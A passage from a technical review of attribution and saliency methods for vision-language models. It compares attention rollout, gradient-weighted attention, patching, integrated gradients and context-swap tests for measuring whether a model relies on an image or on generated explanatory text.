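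The experiment does not rule out a direct path from the image to the last position. Blocking attention between them in a nine-layer window leaves 31 layers in which the last position can still attend to the image. The text can also supply image information that the last position no longer gets directly.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* identifies different recipients of image information. The researchers asked ten models to name the main object in each of 200 photos. Removing the image information from one attention head at a time showed little. In 80 per cent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the change in the answer's logit. The researchers therefore disabled many combinations of heads and fitted a linear model to predict the logit based on which heads were still on. This explained more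 than 77 per cent of the variance on average in each of the ten models.

The researchers kept only the most important heads active and blocked the text positions, one by one, from receiving image information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the information went to parts of the role marker "ASSISTANT" and to the colon after it, the last position of the prompt. Very little went to the question. When only these few positions could receive image information, the selected heads still produced 97.7 per cent of their original logit. Other heads may use other routes, which matters because the study also found many redundant heads.

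A saliency analysis groups the role marker with the template, so some of the photo's influence can appear in the template's score. An analyst who compares only the scores for the image, sentence and context would miss that influence.

The number of attention heads involved seems to depend on the task and the test. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares photos with copies from which an image generator has erased an object, and finds that a handful of heads account for nearly the whole effect. That method tests which activations can bring the object back into the model's answer, whereas disabling a head tests whether that head is necessary. A head may be sufficient for the answer without being necessary if other heads can take over.

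### What patching found

Patching can show which path a model normally uses. The researcher runs the model on two images with the same question, copies the internal vectors of one token group from the second run into the first, and checks which image the answer matches. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the main tests on InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-1.5. The model had to name an object, or say where it was relative to another object or in the picture. Some images showed simple coloured shapes and others were natural photos.

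When the researchers replaced the vectors of all the question's tokens in every layer, the answers followed those vectors at the following rates:

| Task | Coloured shapes | Natural photos |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relative position | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

The question was the same in both runs, so any difference between the two sets of vectors came from the images. For relative position, the model therefore took visual information mostly from text tokens. It still depended heavily on the image, since its accuracy on natural photos was 85.1 per cent with the image and 26.4 per cent without it. In the target row, much of that dependence would probably be counted as reliance on text.

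The contrast in the bottom row suggests that the path can change with the data even when the task stays the same. Salazar and colleagues suspect that cluttered photos force the model to find the object before it can work out its position. The way they built the pairs may also contribute, since the shapes could appear in four positions, whereas the natural pairs consisted of left-right questions and mirrored photos. Either way, a path found on simple test images may not be the one a model uses on social-media posts.

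How the model uses the image also depends on the prompt. In object naming, the model used the image directly when the question was open, but the text tokens became important when the prompt listed the possible answers. Prompts for sarcasm or sentiment usually list the labels, so the indirect path is more plausible for those tasks, although the experiment included no generated context.

Salazar and colleagues also show that blocking a path can have little effect even when the model normally uses it. In their patching test, the model used the direct path to name objects in natural photos, yet blocking that path in all layers raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The question tokens already held enough information for the model to answer without it. When the researchers replaced the photo with random noise but kept the question's vectors from the original run, the model still named the right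 object in 81.9 per cent of cases.

Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 34.9 points for relative position in natural photos and by 18.3 points for position in the picture. Blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered it by at most 1.6 points. Salazar and colleagues did not block the prompt's special tokens, and suggest that these tokens may have carried the information instead. That would fit the role-marker finding from the study of attention heads.

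Another patching experiment shows why late layers can wrongly suggest that the image is unused. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5-7B name the subject of a picture, usually a celebrity, and inserted image-token vectors from a different picture. When they inserted the vectors at layers up to about 20 of 32, the model named the different picture's subject. At later layers, it named the original subject, so the information had already left the image tokens. In two variants with a different language model, the switch came at layers 17 and 24.

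In this task the answer can only come from the picture, yet the image tokens hardly matter in the last third of LLaVA-1.5-7B's layers. Yin and colleagues reported that image tokens in the same model are 0.03 per cent as important as instruction tokens.

### Carrying scores through the layers

Several methods follow influence through intermediate tokens instead of reading one row. The oldest in common use is *attention rollout*, by Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. To represent the residual connection, it averages each layer's attention matrix, taken over all heads, with the identity matrix $I$:

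$$\hat A_l=0.5A_l+0.5I.$$

Multiplying the matrices from the last layer back to the first gives each input token's share in each final vector. This is the same as multiplying the weights along every path between the two and adding up the products, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) illustrates with three tokens and two layers.

Take a prompt with one image token, one context token and the target position, in that order, and a model with two layers. The attention weights are:

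| Reading token | Layer | To image | To context | To target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Context | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Context | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Target | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Target | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In layer 2, the target position gives the image no attention at all. Averaging with the identity matrix turns the target's layer-2 row into (0, 0.4, 0.6). In layer 1, the context's row becomes (0.3, 0.7, 0) and the target's becomes (0.05, 0.1, 0.85). The image's share in the final target vector is then

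$$0\times1+0.4\times0.3+0.6\times0.05=0.15.$$

The middle term, 0.12, is the image's contribution through the context token. The last term, 0.03, is the contribution that passed directly from the image to the target in layer 1 and was carried forward by the residual connection. Together they give the image a share of 0.15, which adds up to 1 with the context's share of 0.34 and the target's own share of 0.51.

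Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and ranked the words by the effect on the correct class. Across 2,000 sentences, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.29 with the ranking by last-layer attention and 0.71 with the ranking by rollout. On a larger sentiment classifier, where they used gradients instead of word replacement, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. Their alternative method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and did about as well as rollout or slightly better. Its computation time grows with the fourth power of the prompt length, so it is impractical with hundreds of image tokens.

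The test model let every word attend to every other, but Abnar and Zuidema warn that in models where tokens can attend only backwards, rollout favours the start of the prompt, which is usually where the image is. In the three-token example, if every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the image's share in the target rises from 32 per cent after two layers to more than 99.99 per cent after 40. Rollout can therefore replace an image score that is too low with one that is far too high. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for how many positions can attend to each token.

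### Adding gradients to the propagation

Rollout uses no gradients, so it gives the same result for every possible label. A later rule, which *GLIMPSE* adapts from work by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, multiplies attention by the gradient, discards negative products and averages over heads. Call the result $E_l$. The rule starts with $R=I$ and updates it at each layer, from first to last:

$$R\leftarrow R+E_lR.$$

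Suppose the products in layer 1 of the same small model are 0.30 for the context attending to the image, 0.05 for the target attending to the image, and 0.10 for the target attending to the context. In layer 2, the product for the target attending to the context is 0.40, and all other products are zero.

After layer 1, the context's row of $R$ is (0.30, 1, 0) and the target's is (0.05, 0.10, 1). Layer 2 adds 0.40 times the context's row to the target's row, making it (0.17, 0.50, 1). Adding up the target-row products would give the image 0.05 and the context 0.50. Propagation raises the image's score to 0.17 but leaves the context's at 0.50, so the 0.12 that reached the target from the image through the context counts toward both scores.

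The size of that 0.12 is also hard to interpret. The gradient in the product 0.30 already reflects how strongly the target uses the context token later, so multiplying by 0.40 counts that use twice. *GLIMPSE* reduces this problem by rescaling each row of $E_l$ to sum to 1, so that each entry is a share of the token's input.

*GLIMPSE* also multiplies $E_l$ by a layer weight $\alpha_l$, and prints the update as $R\leftarrow R+(I+\alpha_lE_l)R$. This counts the old $R$ twice, so each additional step on a path halves the path's weight relative to shorter paths. With $\alpha_l=1$ and the products above, the target's row would be (0.22, 1.00, 4), and the image's relevance would fall from 34 to 22 per cent of the context's. The code may not contain the extra term, so anyone re-implementing the method should check.

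Indirect paths carry little weight in *GLIMPSE*. The layer weights add up to 1, so all the paths with two readings together have at most half the weight of those with one. The depth prior reduces the weight of the early layers much further. With the published setting of 0.2 and a 64-layer model, the last 12 layers hold about 91 per cent of the prior and the first 16 hold less than 0.01 per cent. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that information moves from the image to the question in the first quarter of the layers.

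The method's results nevertheless depend on the prior. On Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the researcher compared the maps with heatmaps of where people looked when answering the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.250 for *GLIMPSE*, but −0.167 without the prior. The older rule scored −0.153 when it used all layers and 0.171 when it used only the last 12. The usual explanation for this improvement is that noise builds up over many layers, but using only the last 12 may also leave out the first leg of the indirect path.

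A second test hid the image patches that each method ranked highest and measured the model's remaining confidence in its response, where lower is better. Averaged over the first 30 per cent of patches, confidence was 0.617 for *GLIMPSE*, 0.723 for raw attention, 0.901 for rollout and 0.589 for the human heatmaps. *Saliency-R1*, however, found that rollout did better than raw attention on image captions by the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scoring 58.5 against 73.5 at 30 per cent deletion.

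### Two newer methods

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients from every layer but does not multiply them through the layers. At each layer, the method converts the last position's vector into a logit for the chosen word, as if the model ended there. It takes the gradient of that logit with respect to the last position's attention to the image tokens, then sums over layers. Each term covers only what the last position reads from the image in that layer, so DEX-AR still measures the direct path. It also gives more weight to heads whose strongest gradient is on the image and drops heads whose strongest gradient is on text. Treating heads this way helps produce a clean map of the image, but it rules out a fair comparison with the generated context.

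DEX-AR's maps do find relevant regions. The researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels in 5,000 ImageNet photos with an average colour and measured how much less certain the model became of the correct text. On BakLLaVA, DEX-AR scored 18.10 and the next best method 13.50 (higher is better). On LLaVA-1.5, it scored only slightly higher than raw attention, at 2.31 against 2.17. On a set of photos with outlined objects, DEX-AR's maps for LLaVA-1.5 overlapped with the objects by 36.3 per cent, compared with 28.9 per cent for the next best method.

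*Saliency-R1* traces the image's influence through generated text. It multiplies the image-reasoning and reasoning-answer attention matrices for each head in each layer. It then uses the product, instead of the answer's direct attention to the image, to calculate how much each image token contributes to the answer's logit.

Both factors come from the same layer, but information needs at least two layers to pass from the image through a reasoning token to the answer. When the answer attends to a reasoning token in layer 5, it receives information from the token's vector as it was before the token attended to the image in that layer. In the three-token example, with the context as the reasoning, the method would multiply 0.6 by 0.2 in layer 1 and 0.1 by 0.8 in layer 2. It would leave out the strongest route, which is 0.6 in layer 1 followed by 0.8 in layer 2.

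The evidence for the tracing step is also indirect. The deletion tests in *Saliency-R1* cover maps for single tokens, without tracing. The researchers tested tracing by using the maps as a training signal. A model trained with traced maps did better on average than one trained with maps that added up the reasoning tokens' scores. This shows that traced maps are useful for training, but they may still measure influence incorrectly. The researchers justify their focus on direct contributions by citing earlier work in which indirect ones were minor. The patching results for relative position suggest that indirect contributions are not minor in all visual tasks.

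### What propagation still misses

Attention is only part of what each layer does. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that rollout leaves out normalization and the *multilayer perceptrons*, the parts of a layer that transform each position's vector separately. Suppose the word "water" collects visual information in layer 3 and a perceptron in layer 4 erases it. Rollout would still pass the image's share on to the target position. The gradient-based rules are sensitive to such changes through the gradient, but they too combine layers using only attention matrices. Discarding negative products also hides any path by which the photo lowers the label's score.

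The published tests rank patches within an image or words within a sentence, so they do not check whether scores are comparable between the image and the generated context. Multiplying every image token's score by ten would not change the order of the patches, and therefore would not change the deletion results, but it could move the image's total score from far below that of the generated context to far above it. A test of source scores would have to remove whole sources and compare the resulting changes in the logit difference with the propagated totals.

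Propagation within the second-stage run cannot recover the mediated effect either, because measuring it requires running the first stage again.

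## When the gradient itself misleads

A saliency score can overestimate or underestimate how much a source matters, even when the target position attends to that source directly. The error can be large enough to change whether the photo or the explanation appears to matter more.

### High confidence shrinks the score

A score computed from the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the label. For the loss $-\ln p_y$, the gradient with respect to a token's logit is $p_y-1$ for the label's own token and $p_c$ for any other token $c$. The gradient for the label's logit is −0.4 at a probability of 0.6 and −0.001 at 0.999. With two possible labels, every saliency score contains the factor $1-p_y$. Two posts can therefore have scores that differ 400-fold even if swapping the photo would change the logit difference by 0.3 in both.

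The gradient can be especially misleading when comparing the image's score with and without generated context. If the explanation raises the probability of "sarcastic" from 0.6 to 0.999, the image's score drops sharply, as though the explanation had displaced the image, even though the image's effect on the logit difference may not have changed.

Averages give the most extra weight to uncertain posts when the loss uses the correct label and the model gets some posts wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 76 posts and only 0.2 on 24 others, which it gets wrong. All else being equal, the 24 errors supply 96 per cent of the total score. An analyst can detect the problem by plotting each post's layer total against $1-p_y$. Low numerical precision can make the problem worse. If the software computes the softmax in the 16-bit format bfloat16, a probability of 0.999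 rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient for the label's logit becomes zero.

Shares within a post, the remedy mentioned earlier, fully remove the influence of confidence only when there are two labels. The general formula shows why a full vocabulary is different. Writing $\ell_c$ for the logit of token $c$, the gradient for one attention weight $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A}=-(1-p_y)\sum_{c\neq y}q_c\,\frac{\partial(\ell_y-\ell_c)}{\partial A},\qquad q_c=\frac{p_c}{1-p_y}.$$

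The factor $1-p_y$ is the same for every attention weight in every layer, so dividing one score by another cancels it. With a single rival, $q_c$ is 1 and nothing else depends on confidence. With thousands of rivals, the gradient is an average over all of them, weighted by $q_c$, and these weights can shift from post to post.

An explanation token and an image token might have products of attention and gradient of 0.6 and 0.2 when the rival is "not", the start of the other label, but 0.1 and 0.3 when it is "The", the start of an unrelated sentence. If "not" has 90 per cent of the remaining probability and "The" has 10, the explanation token gets 72 per cent of the score. If the proportions are reversed, it gets 34 per cent, although neither token's effect on the choice between the labels has changed. The analyst can avoid this by differentiating the logit difference, or by computing the loss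 from a softmax over the two labels alone and then using each token's share of the score.

### A slope need not predict a large change

The logit difference removes the confidence factor, but its gradient is still a slope at the current input, and removing a source is a large change. Softmax functions inside the model are one reason the gradient differs from the effect of removing a source. Suppose an attention head gives one token a weight of 0.999 and another token 0.001. Lowering the first token's raw attention score by 10, before the softmax, would cut its weight to 0.04. The slope there is only about 0.001 per unit, so a linear estimate gives a fall of 0.01.

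Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied this failure in *attribution patching*, a fast approximation to the patching experiments described earlier. Instead of copying a vector $a'$ from another run and rerunning the model, the method multiplies the difference between the two vectors by the gradient in the original run:

$$(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}.$$

With an attention weight as $a$ and zero as $a'$, this is the saliency product with its sign reversed. In the text-only model Pythia-12B, the method missed many important query and key vectors, which determine the attention weights, because a saturated softmax hid their effects. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only from there on, corrected many of these misses. This correction takes less computation than two forward passes. A saliency score starts from the attention weight, so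 the softmax in the same head cannot distort it in this way, but softmaxes in later layers can.

Kramár and colleagues describe another cause of misses, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the photo raises the logit difference by 0.50 directly and lowers it by 0.45 through the explanation. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimated total is 0.005 instead of 0.05. To reduce such misses, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. For a 40-layer model, this adds 40 backward passes.

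### Correcting the slope, and what it costs

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a change $\delta$ in an activation,

$$D(a+\delta)-D(a)\approx\delta\cdot\nabla D+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The calculation needs only the product $H\delta$, which one additional backward pass provides. The same correction works for the loss. In the earlier example, zeroing the weight on "water" raised the loss by 0.21 while the slope predicted 0.15. The second-order term adds 0.05, for an estimate of 0.20.

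For larger changes, the method splits $\delta$ into several steps and corrects each one. Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with the results of actual patching in text-only models. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

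| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Backward passes per head | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

On Pythia-410M, the change was too large for a single correction, which overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps removed almost none of the error. Swapping a whole photo changes far more of the model's state than patching one head does, so the correction probably won't fix a source comparison.

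A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order term can still be a sign that the estimate is inaccurate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every estimate for which the ratio of the two terms was above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

*Integrated gradients*, the method in the table's last column, averages the slope along a path from a replacement input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

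$$\text{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_jD\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the language model at position $j$. In the running example, the path might lead from the park photo to the flood photo, with the text unchanged. Suppose the slopes along this path at five evenly spaced blends of the two photos are 0.70, 0.50, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Their average is 0.30, although the slope at the flood photo is close to zero.

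The scores of all image tokens add up to $D(v,s,c)-D(v',s,c)$, which is the reliance $R_v$ and can be computed with two forward passes. For a single source, integrated gradients are therefore worth the extra computation only if the analyst wants to divide the total among the source's tokens. If the path changes the photo and the explanation together, the method divides their joint effect between them, but the replacement explanation must then have the same number of tokens as the original. The blends along the path also don't correspond to any real photo or word.

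One can apply the same idea to attention weights by scaling one layer's weights from zero up to their actual values. With 20 steps for each of 40 layers, this takes 800 backward passes per post, compared with one for the plain score. Zhang and Wang estimate that computing integrated gradients for individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 25 GPU-days per task. Their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours across the tasks on larger models.

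### The absolute value hides opposition

An explanation can be evidence against the label the model chooses. If the photo outweighs it, the explanation's tokens still have large gradients, and the absolute value in the saliency matrix makes them look like the source of the label. This is one way the true explanation and the false statement that the street is dry could receive the same score. If all the token values within each have the same sign, signed sums of +0.12 and −0.12 both become 0.12.

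Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often such confusion occurs. For each input, they removed the word or image region with the largest score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction that the score's sign implied. The percentages below are failure rates on this test.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about photos |
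|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |

Attention weights are never negative, so the last row corresponds to the saliency matrix for a single head. On questions about photos, discarding the sign raised the failure rate from 6 to 25 per cent. But the test covered only the top-scoring feature of each input, and the models were much smaller than current ones. Liu and colleagues also found that failures became more common as they added layers, so 6 per cent may be too low for a model with 40 layers.

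The signed sum recommended earlier avoids this. Reporting each source's positive and negative totals separately is even more informative, because tokens within a source can also oppose one another. An explanation with totals of +0.20 and −0.08 contains some words that support the label and others that oppose it, which neither the net 0.12 nor the absolute 0.28 shows. Heads can cancel in the same way, as shown earlier.

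### What lies outside the attention weights

Replacing a photo changes the attention weights and also the vectors that they carry. The score for one connection is $A\,z_j\cdot g$, with $z_j$ as before and $g$ as the gradient of the logit difference at the head's output. If a different photo changes the weight to $A'$ and the vector to $z'_j$, the first-order change in the logit difference is

$$(A\,z_j-A'z'_j)\cdot g.$$

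Suppose the weight is 0.02 for both photos, while $z_j\cdot g$ is 0.5 for the flood and 0.4 for the park. The flood photo's score is 0.010, but swapping the photos changes the logit difference by only 0.002. The other 0.008 comes from something the two photos share, perhaps that both are outdoor scenes. Taking the difference between two runs removes this shared part but requires one more forward pass.

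*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the common part within a single run. It subtracts the average vector of all image tokens from each image token before scoring it, and does the same for text tokens with their own average. The score uses no gradients and measures how well the remaining vector aligns with the update at the reading position. In a test described below, this subtraction improved the ranking of tokens only slightly.

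The saliency matrix, like rollout, has no entries for the multilayer perceptrons. In one layer, the target position may receive the information that the street is flooded and that the writer calls the day lovely. A perceptron at that position may then turn the mismatch into evidence of sarcasm. The gradients account for this step, but the layer where it happens can have a score near zero. A layer curve therefore shows where information reaches the target position, which may not be where the model's answer is determined.

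Multiplying each perceptron's output at the target position by its gradient would show which perceptrons matter, but not which source they used, because their input already mixes the photo, the sentence and the explanation. Perceptrons are also hard to score consistently. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) found that, on a benchmark of text-only models, they accounted for much of the disagreement between its method and others.

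### Attention sinks

Sinks among the image tokens remain a problem even when the template is in a separate group. In *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference*, Wei, Shi and Inoue (2024) multiplied each attention weight in InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 by the length of the vector it scales, which should reduce the score of a sink with a near-zero vector. The first five image tokens still received far more of this weighted attention than the others across all layers.

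In the earlier comparison of sums, the image totaled 0.288 and the context 0.120. If five image tokens accounted for 0.180, the other 571 would total 0.108, less than the context's total, and the ranking would depend on whether those five tokens carried information about this particular photo. One indication is how much their scores vary between posts. A token that adds nearly the same amount for every post is no more informative about the label than the system prompt.

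Multiplying attention by its gradient gives some attention sinks scores near zero, which can hide their effect on the strength of a head's output. Suppose a sink takes 80 per cent of a head's attention but contributes almost no content because its value vector is near zero, and the attention-gradient products for the remaining tokens add up to 0.1. The sink's score is about zero, but masking it would multiply the other weights by five and, to first order, raise the logit difference by 0.4.

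*Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* filters out sinks by comparing adjacent layers. It marks an image token in each layer where the token's attention exceeds a multiple of that layer's average, then counts only the layers where the token was not already marked in the previous layer. Sinks score low because they are marked in nearly every layer, while relevant regions are marked in only some. This works for mapping relevant image regions, but it also discounts a relevant token that stays important for ten layers in a row. When comparing sources, it is safer to identify the sinks over many posts and report every total with and without them.

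### Randomization tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working backwards, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. They also trained classifiers on shuffled labels. A map that looks the same for a trained and a random network cannot explain what the network learned. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed. Maps that multiplied the gradient by the input could still look like the input after randomization.

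That last result also applies to attention times gradient, where the attention weight takes the place of the input. Randomizing the last ten layers does not change the attention weights in earlier layers, so a map of the scores may keep much of its shape. An analyst can run the test on group totals, such as the context's share in layer 15. If that share is about the same after randomization, it reflects the layout of the prompt or the model's general attention patterns more than the choice of label. If the share does change, that is only weak evidence that the method works, since pure noise would also change from one network to the next.

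### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights do not explain the predictions of text classifiers. The weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that choosing new weights separately for each example ignores how the model produces its weights. They trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention, and how well this worked depended on the dataset. They also pointed out that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Liu and colleagues describe Wiegreffe and Pinter as holding that attention can be a faithful explanation in certain cases.

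The dispute was about attention without gradients, mostly in small recurrent networks. Using the gradient addresses part of the criticism, but the comparison of zeroing and masking showed that it doesn't help when several tokens carry equivalent vectors. Their gradients are equal, so their saliency scores reproduce the attention weights.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) illustrates this case with two tokens that each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, and a third token with weight and value 0. Masking either of the first two changes nothing, but masking both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient with respect to the raw attention scores, before the softmax, nearly vanishes in such cases. The gradient with respect to the weights does not, and attention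 times gradient gives each of the two tokens 0.5. If both belong to the explanation, their total of 1 matches the effect of masking them together. If one belongs to the photo, the even split is little evidence of what removing the photo would do.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory. For sufficiently flexible models, no test that uses only such a method's scores can, in the worst case, do better than random guessing at telling how the output responds to changes in a feature near the current input. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output for a baseline. It is *linear* if, when the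 model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

An example with one feature shows why. Two models both output 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and 1 at the current input, where the feature is 1. Between these points, the first model's output rises steadily, while the second's rises above 1 and is still falling when the feature reaches 1. Integrated gradients give the feature a score of 1 in both models, although increasing it further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

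In experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing on almost every task. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods performed comparably to guessing. The image tests scored single pixels, which are much smaller units than whole sources.

The theorem does not cover attention times gradient, because the products in a layer do not add up to a difference between two outputs, but this does not make the method reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and removing a photo is not a small change. The theorem also does not rule out the use of integrated gradients described above. If only the photo varies and the analyst asks about one particular replacement, completeness guarantees the right total, though the score may still be uninformative about any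 other replacement.

Several replies question the two properties or the choice of features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, but gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. This favours scoring whole sources rather than single tokens, though it does not validate any particular way of adding up token scores.

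Arora and colleagues follow a suggestion by Bilodeau and colleagues to optimize directly for the question of interest. Their method learns a ranking of a model's components such that keeping only the top ones preserves the output as well as possible. The first training step is equivalent to a centred version of activation times gradient, and later steps can correct the gradient's errors. On a benchmark for finding important components, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply because the method produces an ordering and optimizes a chosen loss. However, an ordering does not measure how much the model relies on the context relative to the image.

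### Tests on vision-language models

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports the closest published test of a gradient-weighted attention score. It evaluated 11 existing methods on whether they highlight the relevant part of an X-ray. Gradient-weighted attention highlighted nearly all of the relevant area, but also so much else that its precision was very low. Integrated gradients also performed poorly. If an image's scores are spread over irrelevant patches, their sum may be a poor measure of whether the model used the right evidence.

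*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) calls gradients through the visual encoder unreliable proxies for causal influence. This objection does not apply directly to layer-wise saliency, because its gradients stop at the language model's attention weights, before the encoder.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable between images and text, which matters more when comparing sources. They had Qwen3-VL-8B answer questions from six benchmarks, ranked all image and prompt tokens together, and restored or removed them in that order while tracking the likelihood of the original response. Existing methods ranked few image tokens near the top. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs, but two of the methods had no image patches in their top ten tokens, and option letters and punctuation took up much of the ranking. The seven methods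 compared did not include plain attention times gradient, so the bias against image tokens may be larger or smaller for that score.

The researchers' own method follows all paths through the reasoning text and then rescales the image scores. For the rescaling, they measure how much the log-probability of the response falls when they mask the image ($D_I$), the text ($D_T$) or both ($D_{IT}$). The image's contribution is

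$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\,(D_I+D_{IT}-D_T),$$

and the formula for the text is the same with $I$ and $T$ exchanged. If the three falls are 2, 6 and 7, the image's contribution is 1.5 and the text's is 5.5, so the image's share is 21 per cent.

On the restoration test, where higher is better, the full method scored 0.610. It scored 0.602 without the rescaling, 0.599 without subtracting average vectors, and 0.470 without the indirect paths, so most of the gain came from following indirect paths. The internal scores only rank the tokens within each source, but the balance between image and text in the final scores comes entirely from masking whole sources.

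## Testing the score by changing the context and the image

A saliency curve estimates how changing a source would affect the logit difference, without making the change. To claim reliance, an analyst has to change the generated context or the image, rerun the second stage and measure how far the logit difference moves. Saving the generated context as fixed text keeps it the same in every run, so the test leaves out the effects of letting the first stage write a new one.

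| Change | What a drop in the logit difference reflects | How the change can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the context | The presence of any context, whatever it says | The prompt gets shorter and may refer to missing text |
| Use another post's context | Details specific to this post | The borrowed text may argue for the other label |
| Edit the context to contradict the image | How much the disputed statement counts against the image | An awkward edit may stand out as false |
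| Use a grey image | Any visual content | Blank images are probably rare in training |
| Use another post's image | The content of this photo | The context now describes a different picture |
| Replace the sentence | The wording of the post | The context or question may quote the old words |
| Block attention to a source | Reading from that source in the chosen layers | The model never trained with those connections cut |

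Accuracy can hide changes that the logit difference would show. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used a prompt to suppress several models' reasoning, and every model became less certain of its answers, even where its accuracy improved.

### Changing the context and the sentence

Deleting a source can worsen a model's output for reasons unrelated to the source's content. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) had seven models write captions after seeing example images with captions. Blacking out the example images made little difference to most models. Deleting the images but keeping their captions made Idefics2 (Base) much worse, probably because it had trained on documents that alternate images and text. An analyst who had only deleted the images might have concluded that Idefics2 relied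 on their content.

Replacing a generated context with neutral text of the same length is safer than deleting it, provided the heading stays in place. Testing both shows how much of the effect of deletion comes from the change in format.

Using another post's context preserves the usual style and length, but what the swap tests depends on the donor post's label. For example, the flooded-street post could be given the explanation of a different sarcastic post, ending "The writer means the opposite of the words." If the logit difference barely changes, the model probably relies on that conclusion and not on the details about water. A donor explanation that argues for a sincere reading changes both the details and the conclusion, so it tests them together. It is worth using several donors for each label and reporting the results for each label separately.

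Adding any new statement to the context can change the score, so an edited context needs control statements for comparison. *ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides a scheme for choosing them and 1,500 test items, but no model results. It distinguishes statements that are true of the image, false of this image but possible elsewhere, and false everywhere, and it separates statements related to the scene from unrelated ones. For a photo of a flooded street, "The street is dry" contradicts the image, "Water flows uphill" is false everywhere, and "The Nile is the longest river" is unrelated. If the Nile statement lowers the logit difference by 0.2 and "The street is dry" lowers it by 1.9, most of the second drop comes from the statement's content. ENTRAP-VL has three statements per condition, so an analyst can check whether a result depends on one particular wording.

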